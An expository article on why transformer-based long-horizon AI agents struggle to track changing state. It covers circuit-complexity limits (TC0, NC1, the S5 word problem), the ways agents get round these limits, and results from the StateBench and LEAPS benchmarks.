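# State-tracking limits and the coherence of long-horizon AI agents' world models

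## What it means for an agent to track state

State tracking means computing something's current state from its starting state and the sequence of updates to it. A person does this when following a chess game from the list of moves, as does a programmer when working out on paper what a variable holds after a loop has run. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) treats state tracking as central to several things that language models do, including following chess moves, evaluating Python code and tracking the entities in a story.

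State tracking has become more important in practice with the rise of long-horizon agents, AI models that observe, reason and act in a loop over many dependent steps. An agent that spends hours repairing a large program edits files, runs commands and receives new instructions. Its next step is right only if it fits the state in which the earlier steps left the program. Most such agents run on transformers, neural networks that process their whole input in parallel, and theorists have found a limit on the updates that a transformer can combine in one pass. It is less clear whether this limit constrains agents, because they have other ways to find out the current state.

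Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write the process as a formula:

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here sₜ is the state after t updates, xₜ is the latest update, and f is the rule that turns the old state and the update into the new state. Computing sₜ with this rule requires sₜ₋₁, which requires sₜ₋₂, and so on back to the starting state s₀. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that read very long inputs, separates state tracking from recall, where the answer is somewhere in the text and the model only has to find it. A coding agent uses recall to find the code relevant to its current step, but it needs state tracking to know what the repository contains after many edits, because the result may not appear in any single passage of its history.

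### Five services on five servers

Suppose an agent manages five services, each on its own server, and a log records each time two servers swapped services. The table traces four log entries.

| Log entry | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Server 4 | Server 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | web | database | cache | queue | search |
| 1. Servers 1 and 2 swap | database | web | cache | queue | search |
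| 2. Servers 2 and 3 swap | database | cache | web | queue | search |
| 3. Servers 3 and 5 swap | database | cache | search | queue | web |
| 4. Servers 1 and 4 swap | queue | cache | search | database | web |

The order of the entries matters. If entry 2 had come before entry 1, the final row would read queue, web, search, cache, database, and three of the five servers would hold a different service. The last entry to mention a server is also not enough to determine which service it holds. Entry 3 is the last to mention server 5, but it shows only that server 5 received whatever server 3 held. Entry 2 shows that server 3's service had come from server 2, and entry 1 shows that it had come from server 1 before that. Only the starting row identifies it as the web service.

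Suppose the agent overlooks entry 2. Its final row is then queue, web, search, database, cache, which has web and cache reversed. If the agent restarts server 2 to restart the web service, it will interrupt the cache instead. The overlooked entry concerned servers 2 and 3, but the errors in the final row are at servers 2 and 5, because entry 3 moved one of them from server 3 to server 5. Applying later swaps correctly can't fix the mistake. Swaps are reversible, so two different arrangements remain different after the same swap. The agent's version stays wrong until a second mistake happens to cancel the first or the agent checks the servers.

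Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, recorded how long such an error can last. There, a language model reads each rearrangement of five items and a separate program combines the readings exactly. In one run over 43,687 events, the model misread event 278, and the computed state was wrong from that event to the end, 43,410 positions in all. Lee also ran a version of the server puzzle in which five people swap rooms.

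A configuration value behaves differently. Suppose the log sets a timeout to 30 seconds, then to 60, then to 45 and finally to 90, with thousands of unrelated lines in between. The agent needs only the last write to know that the timeout is 90 seconds. It may have missed or confused all the earlier writes, because each new one replaces the old value and any error in it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) shows the contrast in program code between assigning a new constant to a variable (x = 4, later x = 2) and exchanging the values of two variables ((x, y) = (y, x)). It places these operations on different levels of a four-level scale of difficulty, with exchanges at the top.

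The server puzzle is hard because each step depends on the result of the one before it, which is why researchers use it so often as a test. It requires little memory, since five services have only 120 possible arrangements and seven bits are enough to tell them apart. Each step is also trivial on its own. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) argue in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that ordering objects after a series of swaps is a natural model for state tracking in general because many other tasks, such as evaluating logical expressions, reduce to it.

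### The agent loop

An agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program called a harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. Software converts the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model produces new tokens in reply. The reply is either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop repeats until the model produces a final message, which may take hundreds of calls.

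Codex's requests are stateless. Each one includes the conversation history, so the server does not have to store the conversation between requests. Information about the job can therefore reach the model only through the prompt. The prompt keeps growing, but the context window limits its length. This window is the maximum number of tokens a model can use in one call, including input and output. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter list of items meant to represent it. The agent changes files on the user's machine through its tools, and those files keep their contents whether or not the prompt still mentions them.

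### Inside the model

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, its activations, and passes these through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and further arithmetic combines it with the token's own activations. Each layer processes all the input tokens at once. One run through all the layers is a forward pass, and it yields one output token. The model then adds that token to its input and makes another pass to produce the next one.

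Attention is very good at looking things up, so the model can easily get the timeout by finding the latest line that sets it. Tracking a state that changes with each entry is harder. Mozer and colleagues explain why by picturing the layers as a stack. Suppose the activations at some layer represent the arrangement of the servers after entry 1. Information flows only upwards within a pass, so the network needs a higher layer to combine that arrangement with entry 2, and a still higher one for entry 3. A long enough log needs more layers than the network has. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that some sequences of updates can be reduced to a simpler one-step calculation. The timeout is an easy case because only the last write matters.

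Chain-of-thought, the intermediate text that a model writes and then reads back before it answers or acts, offers a way around the ceiling. Once the model has written down the arrangement after entry 2, that arrangement is part of the input, so the model can start processing entry 3 from its lowest layer. This replaces one deep computation with many sequential passes. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues more generally that progress on many problems requires more serial computation, in which each step waits for the result of the previous one, and that more parallel computation is not enough.

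### World models, belief states and coherence

An agent needs to know both the present state and what its actions will do. In the broad sense that suits agents, a world model is whatever an AI system holds or can reconstruct about the state of its environment and how actions change it. Usage varies a good deal. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, says the core of a world model is predicting the next state from a current state and an action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) restricts the term to compressed models of physical processes. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) is closest to the broad sense. It defines the world model as the information about task and environment that an agent maintains and can use to choose, verify or revise later actions.

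The world model of the agent with the five servers includes both what commands do (a swap exchanges two services) and the current state (the web service now runs on server 5). Either part can fail without the other, so an agent may predict the effect of every command correctly and still act on the wrong server. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar et al., 2026) found that language-model agents with incomplete information did better when they could consult a record of what was known and uncertain about the current state, and that this complemented simulating the results of possible actions.

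Incomplete information is the normal condition of an agent. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) counts software engineering, web navigation and research among the tasks in which a model must infer the state from partial observations over many steps. Even the agent's own actions can leave little trace: *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the case of a command that deletes a file and returns no informative output. The formal tool for such situations is the belief state, which Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, write as

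bₜ(s) = P(sₜ = s | hₜ)

The agent's belief about state s at step t is the probability that the world is in that state, given the history hₜ of everything the agent has done and observed. Suppose that entry 2 of the server log is damaged and shows only that server 2 swapped services with some other server. The agent's belief should then spread over four arrangements, one for each possible partner. If the agent checked server 2 right after the swap, only one arrangement would remain, because the agent could tell from the service now running there which server it came from.

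A world model is coherent when it agrees with itself over time and with the true state of the environment. Luo and colleagues similarly distinguish two kinds of inconsistency in an agent's beliefs. A household robot's record is internally inconsistent if it lists a microwave as both open and closed, and externally inconsistent if it contradicts the latest observation or other evidence from the interaction. Checking for internal contradictions would not catch the mistake of the agent that overlooked entry 2, because its final arrangement consistently places exactly one service on every server. Only a comparison with the log or the servers would expose the mistake.

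Mozer and colleagues give a small example of incoherence over time. They asked a fast version of Google's Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, but no number is both below 41 and above 70. A version that reasons before it answers chose 42 and wrote it in its reasoning, but still answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. They note that some newer models may have been trained to avoid this failure.

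### Where an agent's state can live

An agent's state can be held in the activations inside one forward pass, in the text of the context, or in the environment and files outside the model. The server puzzle can be solved in any of these places. If the agent reads the log and immediately names the right server, its activations have combined all the swaps. The agent can also write out the new arrangement after each log entry, which splits a long problem into many short ones. This works only if it copies correctly and uses what it has written (the Gemini model had its number in writing but didn't use it). Or the agent can run a command that lists what each server is running, so that it doesn't have to combine any swaps.

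An agent cannot always look up the current state in its environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) distinguishes settings such as a computer terminal, which maintain a state that changes with each action, from settings such as web search, where the state exists only implicitly in the history of queries and results. Even when the environment does hold the state, the agent may not see all of it. In *Dude, Where's My State?*, Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that edited a file after a shortened view had left out a line that a correct repair would have changed. The agent's next test failed.

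Mehrotra and colleagues also offer a way to measure how much information an agent must carry forward across its context, external files and memory combined. They put two possible histories in the same group if every possible continuation calls for the same response after either one. With N groups, the agent must preserve at least log₂ N bits. In their example, six investigations of a time-zone bug lead to only four distinct answers about which file to edit and what it should return, so two bits suffice. Similarly, an agent that will have to report the whole server arrangement needs log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits, while one that will only ever have to find the web service needs log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The measure covers only information and does not bound the computation an agent needs to arrive at those bits.

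The theoretical limit applies only to the part of that computation that takes place in the activations. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision cannot combine arbitrarily many swaps of five items in a single forward pass. An agent can still keep track of the arrangement by writing it down or querying the servers. How much the limit affects an agent therefore depends on how many changes it has to combine in its activations between one written record or fresh observation and the next.

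Leading models still fail tests of pure state tracking, and fall to chance on long sequences of swaps in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. However, Lee found that a few leading models could follow 1,000 room swaps without an error when they reasoned at length in writing. The failures seem at odds with agents' ability to complete ever longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR measures task length by the time humans typically need (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025).

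## What one parallel pass can and cannot compute

The limit on a single forward pass comes from circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the circuits that can solve them. A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which takes in bits and outputs one bit. Because each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, theorists work with circuit families, which contain one circuit for every input length n. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) defines a circuit's size as its number of gates and its depth as the longest path from an input to the output. Independent gates can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen one after another, however much hardware there is.

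### Fixed depth and growing depth

TC0 is the class of problems that circuit families can solve with constant depth and a size at most polynomial in the input length. The circuits may use NOT gates, as well as AND, OR and threshold gates with any number of inputs. A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least k of its inputs are 1.

A constant-depth circuit can solve some problems that seem to require step-by-step tracking. Suppose a light is off at the start, and a log records whether somebody flipped its switch at each of n moments. A person would follow the log entry by entry, but a circuit can use a row of threshold gates to count all the flips at once. For each odd number k, it checks whether the log contains at least k flips but not at least k + 1. If one of these checks succeeds, the number of flips is odd and the light is on. The circuit gets wider as the log gets longer, but its depth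 stays the same.

In NC1, circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of n, but each gate takes at most two inputs. NC1 includes all of TC0, because a small tree of two-input gates can compute the same output as a threshold gate. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 also includes problems outside TC0.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve only problems in TC0, and *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* reports and extends this result. Logarithmic precision means that, for an input of n tokens, each number inside the network has c log n bits, for some constant c. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, so the assumption is fairly close to the precision of real hardware. The main operation a circuit has to reproduce is attention, which adds up contributions from all n tokens. Threshold circuits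 can add n numbers of this precision in constant depth, and the total depth stays constant because the number of layers is fixed.

### Why five servers are hard

The server puzzle belongs to NC1 because a circuit can combine neighbouring log entries before using the starting row. In the earlier example, entries 1 and 2 together move the service on server 1 to server 3, the one on server 2 to server 1 and the one on server 3 to server 2. Entries 3 and 4 together swap the services on servers 3 and 5, and those on servers 1 and 4. Combining these two results gives the effect of the whole log, in which the web service moves from server 1 to server 3 and then to server 5. Each round of combining halves the number of rearrangements that remain, so 1,024 entries take ten rounds. Combining two rearrangements involves only 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible cases, so the circuit that does it stays the same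 size as the log grows.

David Barrington proved in 1989 that the puzzle is also as hard as anything in NC1. S5 is the set of all rearrangements of five items, and the yes-or-no form of the S5 word problem asks whether a list of these rearrangements puts every item back where it started. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) states Barrington's result that this problem is NC1-complete under AC0 reductions, which means that it lies in NC1 and that very simple constant-depth circuits can translate every other NC1 problem into it.

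The translation builds an AND gate from two rearrangements, A and B, by carrying out A, then B, then undoing A, then undoing B. Movement stands for "true". If either rearrangement leaves everything in place, the other cancels with its own reversal and nothing moves. If both move items, the four steps can leave some items in new places. With five items, some choices of A and B produce a rearrangement of the same kind as A and B, which can then serve as an input to another such gate. These gates, with a similar device for NOT, can encode any logical formula. Each level of nesting makes the list of rearrangements four times longer, but NC1 formulas have only logarithmically many levels, so the list stays polynomial in length.

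The trick fails with four items, because after three levels of nesting nothing moves. Groups of rearrangements in which this eventually happens are called soluble, and constant-depth threshold circuits can solve the word problem of every soluble group. In this theory, tracking four services on four servers is therefore easier than tracking five on five, even though the order of the swaps matters in both.

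If TC0 and NC1 are different classes, no fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision can solve the S5 word problem for lists of every length. If one could, the problem would be in TC0. Adding the translation circuit in front would keep the depth constant, so every problem in NC1 would also be in TC0, and the two classes would be equal.

### A conditional limit with no length attached

Nobody has proved that TC0 and NC1 differ. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* notes that theorists have not shown unconditionally that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of a related separation, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns which polynomials small circuits of additions and multiplications can compute. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), ranks it as the year's most important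 result in the field so far, but says it doesn't provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes, which include TC0 and NC1.

Even if the conjecture is true, the result is asymptotic. It implies that any given network must fail on some lists if the lists can be arbitrarily long, but the failures could start at 20 swaps or at 20,000. For any single length, a large enough network could store the answers. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a trained network will succeed on the lengths its depth allows.

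In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal trained networks to compute the running result of a sequence of rearrangements from A5, the 60 rearrangements of five items that an even number of swaps can produce. A5 is not soluble, so its word problem is as hard as that of S5. For each sequence length, they recorded the fewest layers that reached more than 90% accuracy. Transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer. A recurrent neural network, which passes a state from each token to the next, needed only one layer at every length tested.

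The experiment included another group with 60 elements, built from rearrangements of four items and a counter that runs from 0 to 4. This group is soluble, so constant-depth circuits can handle it, yet transformers again needed more layers for longer sequences. The paper suggests that transformers might be weaker than TC0 circuits in general, or that a constant-depth solution might exist but be hard to find through training. Either way, one cannot predict from the complexity class where a real transformer will fail.

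### State-space models share the limit

Some alternatives to the transformer look better suited to tracking state. State-space models read a sequence token by token and update a list of numbers, h, as they go:

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ

This update is linear, so it can be expanded into a sum, even though it resembles the general formula for state tracking, in that each state seems to require computing the previous one first. Each past input contributes a term, multiplied by the product of all the A matrices that came after it. How hard the model is to compute in parallel depends mainly on that product.

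In S4, an early model of this type, the matrix A is the same at every step, so the product is a power of one matrix. In Mamba, a later and more widely used model, A depends on the input but is diagonal. A diagonal matrix can rescale each number in the state but cannot move a number to another position, as a swap requires. The product of diagonal matrices reduces to multiplying ordinary numbers. Threshold circuits can compute both products in constant depth. From this, *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* proves that S4 and Mamba, with fixed depth and logarithmic precision, cannot solve the S5 word problem either, unless TC0 equals NC1. The "illusion" is that a model can carry a state forward in its equations without being able to do the kind of tracking that makes recurrence useful. Designs with less restricted matrices can escape the limit.

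### How the layers run out

The circuit argument shows that a fixed-depth network must fail eventually, but not how. Mozer and colleagues describe how by picturing the layers as a stack, in which each update pushes the state one layer higher until no layer is left.

Mozer and colleagues also identify a problem that begins much earlier, which is that the shallow layers processing later tokens cannot use what the network works out in a deep layer. They illustrate this with a story about Fred, who takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". They discuss a 2025 study in which Lepori and colleagues examined how the language model Gemma2-9B represented this sort of ambiguous word. The representation mixed the two meanings of "bank" in shallow layers and settled on the river bank only deeper in the network. Suppose it settles in the sixth layer, as in Mozer and colleagues'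 diagram. When a later question mentions a cash machine, layers 1 to 5 process it without that conclusion, and the association between banks and cash machines may already have shaped the answer.

Mozer and colleagues show the same confusion in a conversation with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. It recommended footwear for a river bank, then said the bank very probably had a cash machine. The model sometimes answered correctly, and Mozer and colleagues say that newer, more powerful models make the error much less often. The example is still relevant to agents because it involves only one or two inferences. An agent might work out in a deep layer that the web service is now on server 5, but the shallow layers that process the next instruction cannot access that fact unless the agent has written it down.

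### Ways round the depth limit

A transformer can process a sequence of updates with fewer than one layer per update by combining them in pairs, then pairs of pairs, which is the same method that puts the server puzzle in NC1. According to Mozer and colleagues, Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that a number of layers proportional to log n is enough to recognise any regular language on inputs up to length n. A regular language is a set of sequences that a machine with finitely many states can recognise, and the S5 word problem is one example. In 2024, Fagnou and colleagues had found a matching requirement for an entity-tracking task, where n changes of state need log n + 1 layers, and their experiments agreed with the theory.

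The number of rounds of combining grows logarithmically with the length of the log, so doubling the log adds only one round, and 20 rounds would cover about a million swaps. Each round may take several layers, but a network with many tens of layers could still be deep enough for long logs. Mozer and colleagues point out that the proof concerns whether a solution can be constructed, not whether a network can learn it. Learning is probably the more serious obstacle, since small transformers trained directly on StateBench's swaps did not fully learn them even at the lengths used in training.

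Other updates need no chain of intermediate states at all. Mozer and colleagues express this by replacing the repeated rule f with a single function g:

sₜ = f(… f(f(s₀, x₁), x₂) …, xₜ) = g(s₀, x₁, …, xₜ)

If one transformer layer can compute g, the required depth does not depend on the number of updates. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* constructs an attention operation that does this for cases like the timeout that is set several times in a log. The operation gives a high score to every token that writes a value and adds a small bonus that increases with position. The latest write therefore has the highest score and attention copies its value, so tracking the state requires only retrieval.

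How a log is worded can determine whether retrieval is enough. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* proves that following a chess game is NC1-complete if each move is given only as a starting square and a target square. The proof uses a position with a rook and four queens in a row, where twelve moves, six by each side, can swap two of these pieces and leave the rest of the board unchanged. Any list of swaps can therefore be rewritten as chess moves. Standard chess notation, which also names the type of piece that moves, may make the task easier.

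The server log can be made easier in the same way. A reader who sees "Servers 1 and 2 swap" has to know what each server ran before. If the same event is recorded as "Server 1 now runs database, server 2 now runs web", the latest entry about a server is enough to determine what it runs. Whatever wrote the second log still had to combine the updates, one entry at a time.

### Four levels of state tracking

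Many updates fall between the timeout and the server puzzle. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, which introduces the StateBench benchmark, sorts them into four levels, each including the ones below it. The table lists the paper's programming examples and adds some from a software agent's work.

| Level | Update in code | What the update does | Example in an agent's work |
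|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | `let x = 4` | Writes a value once | The identifier of a job, fixed when the job starts |
| Aperiodic | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | Overwrites a value with a new constant | A timeout, or the branch that is checked out |
| Soluble | `x = x + 3` | Computes a new value from the old one | A retry counter, or a setting toggled on and off |
| General finite | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | Exchanges values between variables | Two services that trade servers, or two files that trade names |

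The levels come from a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes. It shows that any system with finitely many states can be built from a few kinds of simple component, arranged in a cascade. Each component responds to the input and to the current state of the components before it. For example, an agent may keep a retry counter for each server and increment the counter of whichever server is selected. The selection is an overwritten value, and the counters respond to it. A system's level depends on the hardest component it needs.

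An update is aperiodic if repeating it eventually stops making a difference. Setting a timeout to 90 seconds twice has the same effect as setting it once. A toggle is not aperiodic, because every press changes its state. Soluble systems may contain such cycles, as counters that return to zero after a prime number of steps, and general finite systems may contain groups like A5. If TC0 and NC1 differ, TC0 circuits can track exactly the finite systems that are soluble.

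How far up the scale a transformer can go depends on its numerical precision. With a fixed number of bits, standard attention can solve exactly the r-trivial problems, although some conventions for rounding and adding numbers allow a few aperiodic ones too. Transformers can find the latest value of a timeout in logs of limited length, but the theorem covers logs of every length. The bonus that marks later positions must take a different value at each of n positions, which needs at least log₂ n bits, so any fixed number of bits is too few for a long enough log.

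Giving the network extra precision only where attention adds up its inputs raises it above the r-trivial level, but it still can't solve every aperiodic problem. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, the problems it can solve with this precision are also those on which theorists expect transformers to generalise to inputs longer than those in training. The paper proves that an idealised transformer with logarithmic precision throughout can solve every soluble problem, and no others if TC0 and NC1 differ. This transformer's attention averages only the highest-scoring tokens, with equal weight. It needs eight layers to implement one counter, which counts how often each size of increment has occurred and then computes the remainder of the total. For standard attention with logarithmic precision, the soluble level is an upper bound, but whether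 the network can solve every problem at that level is an open question.

This proof shows that, at least in the idealised model, a constant-depth solution exists for the soluble group on which transformers needed ever more layers in the earlier experiment. A failure of training is therefore the more likely explanation for that result, though the proof doesn't settle the question for standard attention.

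The levels are more useful as a ranking of difficulty than as literal limits on real networks. Taken literally, they would put real networks near the bottom of the scale, because these networks use a fixed number of bits, often 16 per number. But real inputs also have a maximum length, which weakens any conclusion about what happens as n grows without limit. The ranking agrees fairly well with the performance of leading models, which handle r-trivial and aperiodic problems well but lose accuracy on long soluble and general finite ones.

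### Where an agent's updates fall

Many of the changes an agent makes are overwrites, meaning the result doesn't depend on what was there before. Examples include setting a configuration value, replacing a file and switching branches.

Line numbers are a less obvious kind of counter. If an agent inserts three lines near the top of a file, every line below moves down by three, an update like `x = x + 3`. An agent that remembers a function as starting on line 120 has to add up all the insertions and deletions above it since it last read the file to work out where the function starts now. If it misses one edit, all later line numbers will be wrong until it reads the file again.

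Items can be swapped without a swap command. StateBench implements each swap as a series of copies through a temporary variable, and an agent does much the same when it renames file A to a temporary name, renames B to A and then renames the temporary file to B. References can behave this way too, for instance when a deployment script points "previous" to whatever "current" refers to and later restores it. With at most four items to rearrange, the problem stays at the soluble level. With five or more, it can reach the general finite level if the agent's operations are varied enough to generate a group such as A5 or S5.

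The way events are recorded affects how hard it is to track state, as StateBench's construction shows. StateBench first generates a general finite sequence with copies between variables, then derives an aperiodic sequence by replacing each copy with the value it would have copied. Both versions have the same variables, number of assignments and final state, but the second requires only retrieval. An agent often receives something like the second version because many tools print the new contents after a change, but when a command succeeds silently, the agent has to work from the harder version.

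The scale only partly fits software work because it assumes a finite system fixed in advance, while an agent can create new files and variables as it works. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* leaves the extension to unboundedly many variables to future work and predicts that it will cover many practical tasks.

### How often code needs the harder levels

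To find out whether the upper levels matter outside synthetic tests, the same paper analysed programs from CruxEval, a benchmark of Python functions with given inputs and expected outputs. It measured each program's sensitivity, which is the number of steps in its run at which changing a variable's value could alter the final output. The analysis followed the path each function takes for its given input and unrolled any loops into a sequence of steps.

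Sensitivity, the number of steps where a change would alter the result, is a clue to the level of an update. If a log sets a timeout four times, only a change to the last value can affect the result, but if it adds to a counter four times, changing any increment alters the total. In theory, sensitivity grows more slowly than problem length for aperiodic problems and in proportion to length for the harder levels. StateBench's samples fit this pattern. Their median sensitivity, as a share of steps, was 0.08 for both r-trivial and aperiodic problems, 0.76 for soluble ones and 0.75 for general finite ones.

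The CruxEval functions cluster at very low and very high sensitivity, with a smoother spread in between. The paper concludes that periodic state tracking, which includes both upper levels, is important for evaluating natural code.

This is reasonable evidence that overwriting is not the full explanation, but we can infer very little from it about swaps. The medians for soluble and general finite problems are almost identical, so a high score could come from a running total as easily as from an exchange of variables. The difference matters because only the general finite level lies beyond TC0, so a program full of running totals would not be evidence that code often reaches the theoretical limit.

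High sensitivity doesn't prove that a program is periodic. A function that removes the spaces around a piece of text and then converts it to lower case is highly sensitive, because changing the text at either step changes the output, yet repeating either operation has no further effect. The theoretical link concerns how sensitivity grows with length, which a single short function cannot show. For a similar reason, the sensitivities of StateBench's aperiodic and general finite samples overlap, with some aperiodic samples reaching 0.91 and some general finite ones as low as 0.04.

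CruxEval also tests the execution of self-contained functions, whereas an agent has to follow a history of edits, commands and outputs, and can usually run a function to see what it returns. The CruxEval analysis does not estimate how often line shifts, silent renames and exchanged references occur in such histories. The paper leaves open where periodic updates arise in natural data more broadly, and how much of the practical difference between architectures they account for.

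## Tracking state by reading a long history

An agent that cannot look up the current state has to work it out from its history, which on a long task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Two benchmarks from 2026, StateBench and LEAPS, measure how well models do this. On both, models that find single facts in long inputs with almost perfect accuracy still lose track of the state after a long series of updates. The theoretical limit gives reason to expect this, but other weaknesses could produce the same scores.

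### One sequence in four versions

A StateBench problem lists the starting values of 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables, followed by up to 64,000 assignments, and the model must give the final values. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* derives all four levels from one source sequence, so that they differ as little as possible except in the kind of update. The source is a general finite sequence that mixes swaps with assignments of new constants. Suppose variable a has held 10 since the start, variable b holds 37, and a step in the source copies b into a. The soluble version of this step adds 27 to a. The aperiodic version sets a to 37, and the r-trivial version sets a to 10 again, because every r-trivial assignment repeats the variable's starting value.

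The source sequences contain at most 64 assignments of constants, so the longest sequences consist almost entirely of swaps. A final value in these sequences can depend on a chain of many thousands of copies. The aperiodic version of the same sequence has no such chains.

Some samples labelled "general finite" belong to the easier soluble level because they involve swaps among only two or four variables. In theory, only the samples with 8 or 16 variables are as hard as the puzzle with five servers.

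StateBench presents each problem in six formats. In five of them, the variables are integers in code, spreadsheet cells, painted cubes, people moving between rooms, or coloured status lights. The sixth imitates RULER, an older recall benchmark, and scatters statements about "magic numbers" through unrelated prose.

### Results on StateBench

The benchmark's frontier test used four models released in September 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models had to write out the final state instead of choosing it from a list. All four did well on r-trivial and aperiodic problems. On soluble and general finite problems, their accuracy fell to chance once inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. StateBench's samples use very roughly 15 to 25 tokens per assignment, so this range is several hundred to about 4,000 assignments.

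The aperiodic problems act as a control. They have the same number of assignments in the same places, and the models could still answer them. So the models failed when the answer depended on many of the lines at once, not merely when the input was long.

Smaller open models did worse. These included two 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a transformer and a hybrid that mixes attention with recurrent layers, and several smaller models trained on the same data. All of them were at chance on general finite problems, even the shortest. On aperiodic problems, the 7-billion-parameter models reached only about 90% accuracy, which began to fall at lengths common in their training. These are best-case figures, because the paper reports each model's highest score across the six formats.

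The format made a large difference. Small models were close to perfect on r-trivial problems in the RULER format but close to chance on the same problems worded as spreadsheet instructions. The larger models also handled longer sequences in the RULER format. An r-trivial variable never changes, so the spreadsheet version requires no state tracking. A model that fails it has trouble reading the problem, which must also lower its scores at the harder levels.

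### LEAPS: cups, coins and commits

LEAPS has six state-tracking tasks, three of which are closer to an agent's work than StateBench is. Yen and colleagues tested 30 models on it, told them not to rely on code for state tracking, and compared their scores with those of a naive strategy that makes little use of the history. The table gives the mean score out of 1 on each task, across all the models and input lengths from 8K to 128K tokens.

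| Task | What the model must work out | Naive answer | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup swapping | Where three balls are after many swaps of cups | Random cups | 0.26 |
| Coins | How many coins three piles hold after additions, removals and swaps | The starting counts | 0.62 |
| Order book | How many shares a new order would trade, and at what average price | The order's own quantity and price | 0.43 |
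| ML development | A valid next command for one of several parallel projects | None | 0.36 |
| Code tracking | The final text of 3–5 lines of code after a series of commits | The original lines | 0.30 |
| Commit re-ordering | Which two neighbouring commits are in the wrong order | A random pair | 0.29 |

Scores are not comparable across rows, because the coins and order book tasks give partial credit for near misses. The cups score is the easiest to interpret because each table has five cups, so random guessing finds a ball one time in five. The average model did only slightly better than that.

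Cup swapping adds a search problem to the server puzzle. The log covers 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, and the question is about one table. If a log entry takes about 15 tokens, a log of 128K tokens contains more than 8,000 swaps, but only about 80 involve that table. A person would pick out those 80 and ignore the rest.

The history in the order book task leaves out more of the state. Ten simulated traders send orders to buy, sell or cancel, and the history lists these orders but not the trades that result. The model has to work out every trade to determine which orders are still open.

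The two tasks built from GitHub commits, code tracking and commit re-ordering, are different. A commit shows the new text of the lines it changes, so the latest commit to touch a line usually settles what it says. Code tracking therefore mostly involves overwritten values, the second-easiest level. In commit re-ordering, the model has to find an inconsistency in the history, which it can do by comparing neighbouring commits, without computing the final state of any file. Low scores on these two tasks are a bad sign for coding agents, but they are weak evidence of a limit on tracking swaps.

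### Recall holds up while state tracking declines

To combine tasks with different scoring rules, Yen and colleagues converted each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it is above or below the task's mean. The table shows some models' average z-scores over the six state-tracking tasks.

| Model | 8K tokens | 16K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 2.03 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
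| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 1.56 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.02 | −0.20 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B, base | 0.46 | 0.29 | −0.06 | −0.20 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B, thinking | 0.97 | −0.23 | −0.62 | −0.93 |
| Naive strategy | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.36 | −0.40 |

The three leading models performed almost equally at 8K tokens but differed considerably at 128K. Such differences barely appear in recall tests. The base version of Gemma 4 31B scored 99.8% on recall at 8K tokens and 98.8% at 128K, while its state-tracking performance fell most of the way to that of the naive strategy.

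Yen and colleagues also tested the leading models on inputs of 512K tokens. The models scored close to the maximum on recall, but on the cups, coins and order book tasks they were often no better than the naive strategy, and sometimes worse. Each score comes from at most 50 samples per task, so small differences between models mean little.

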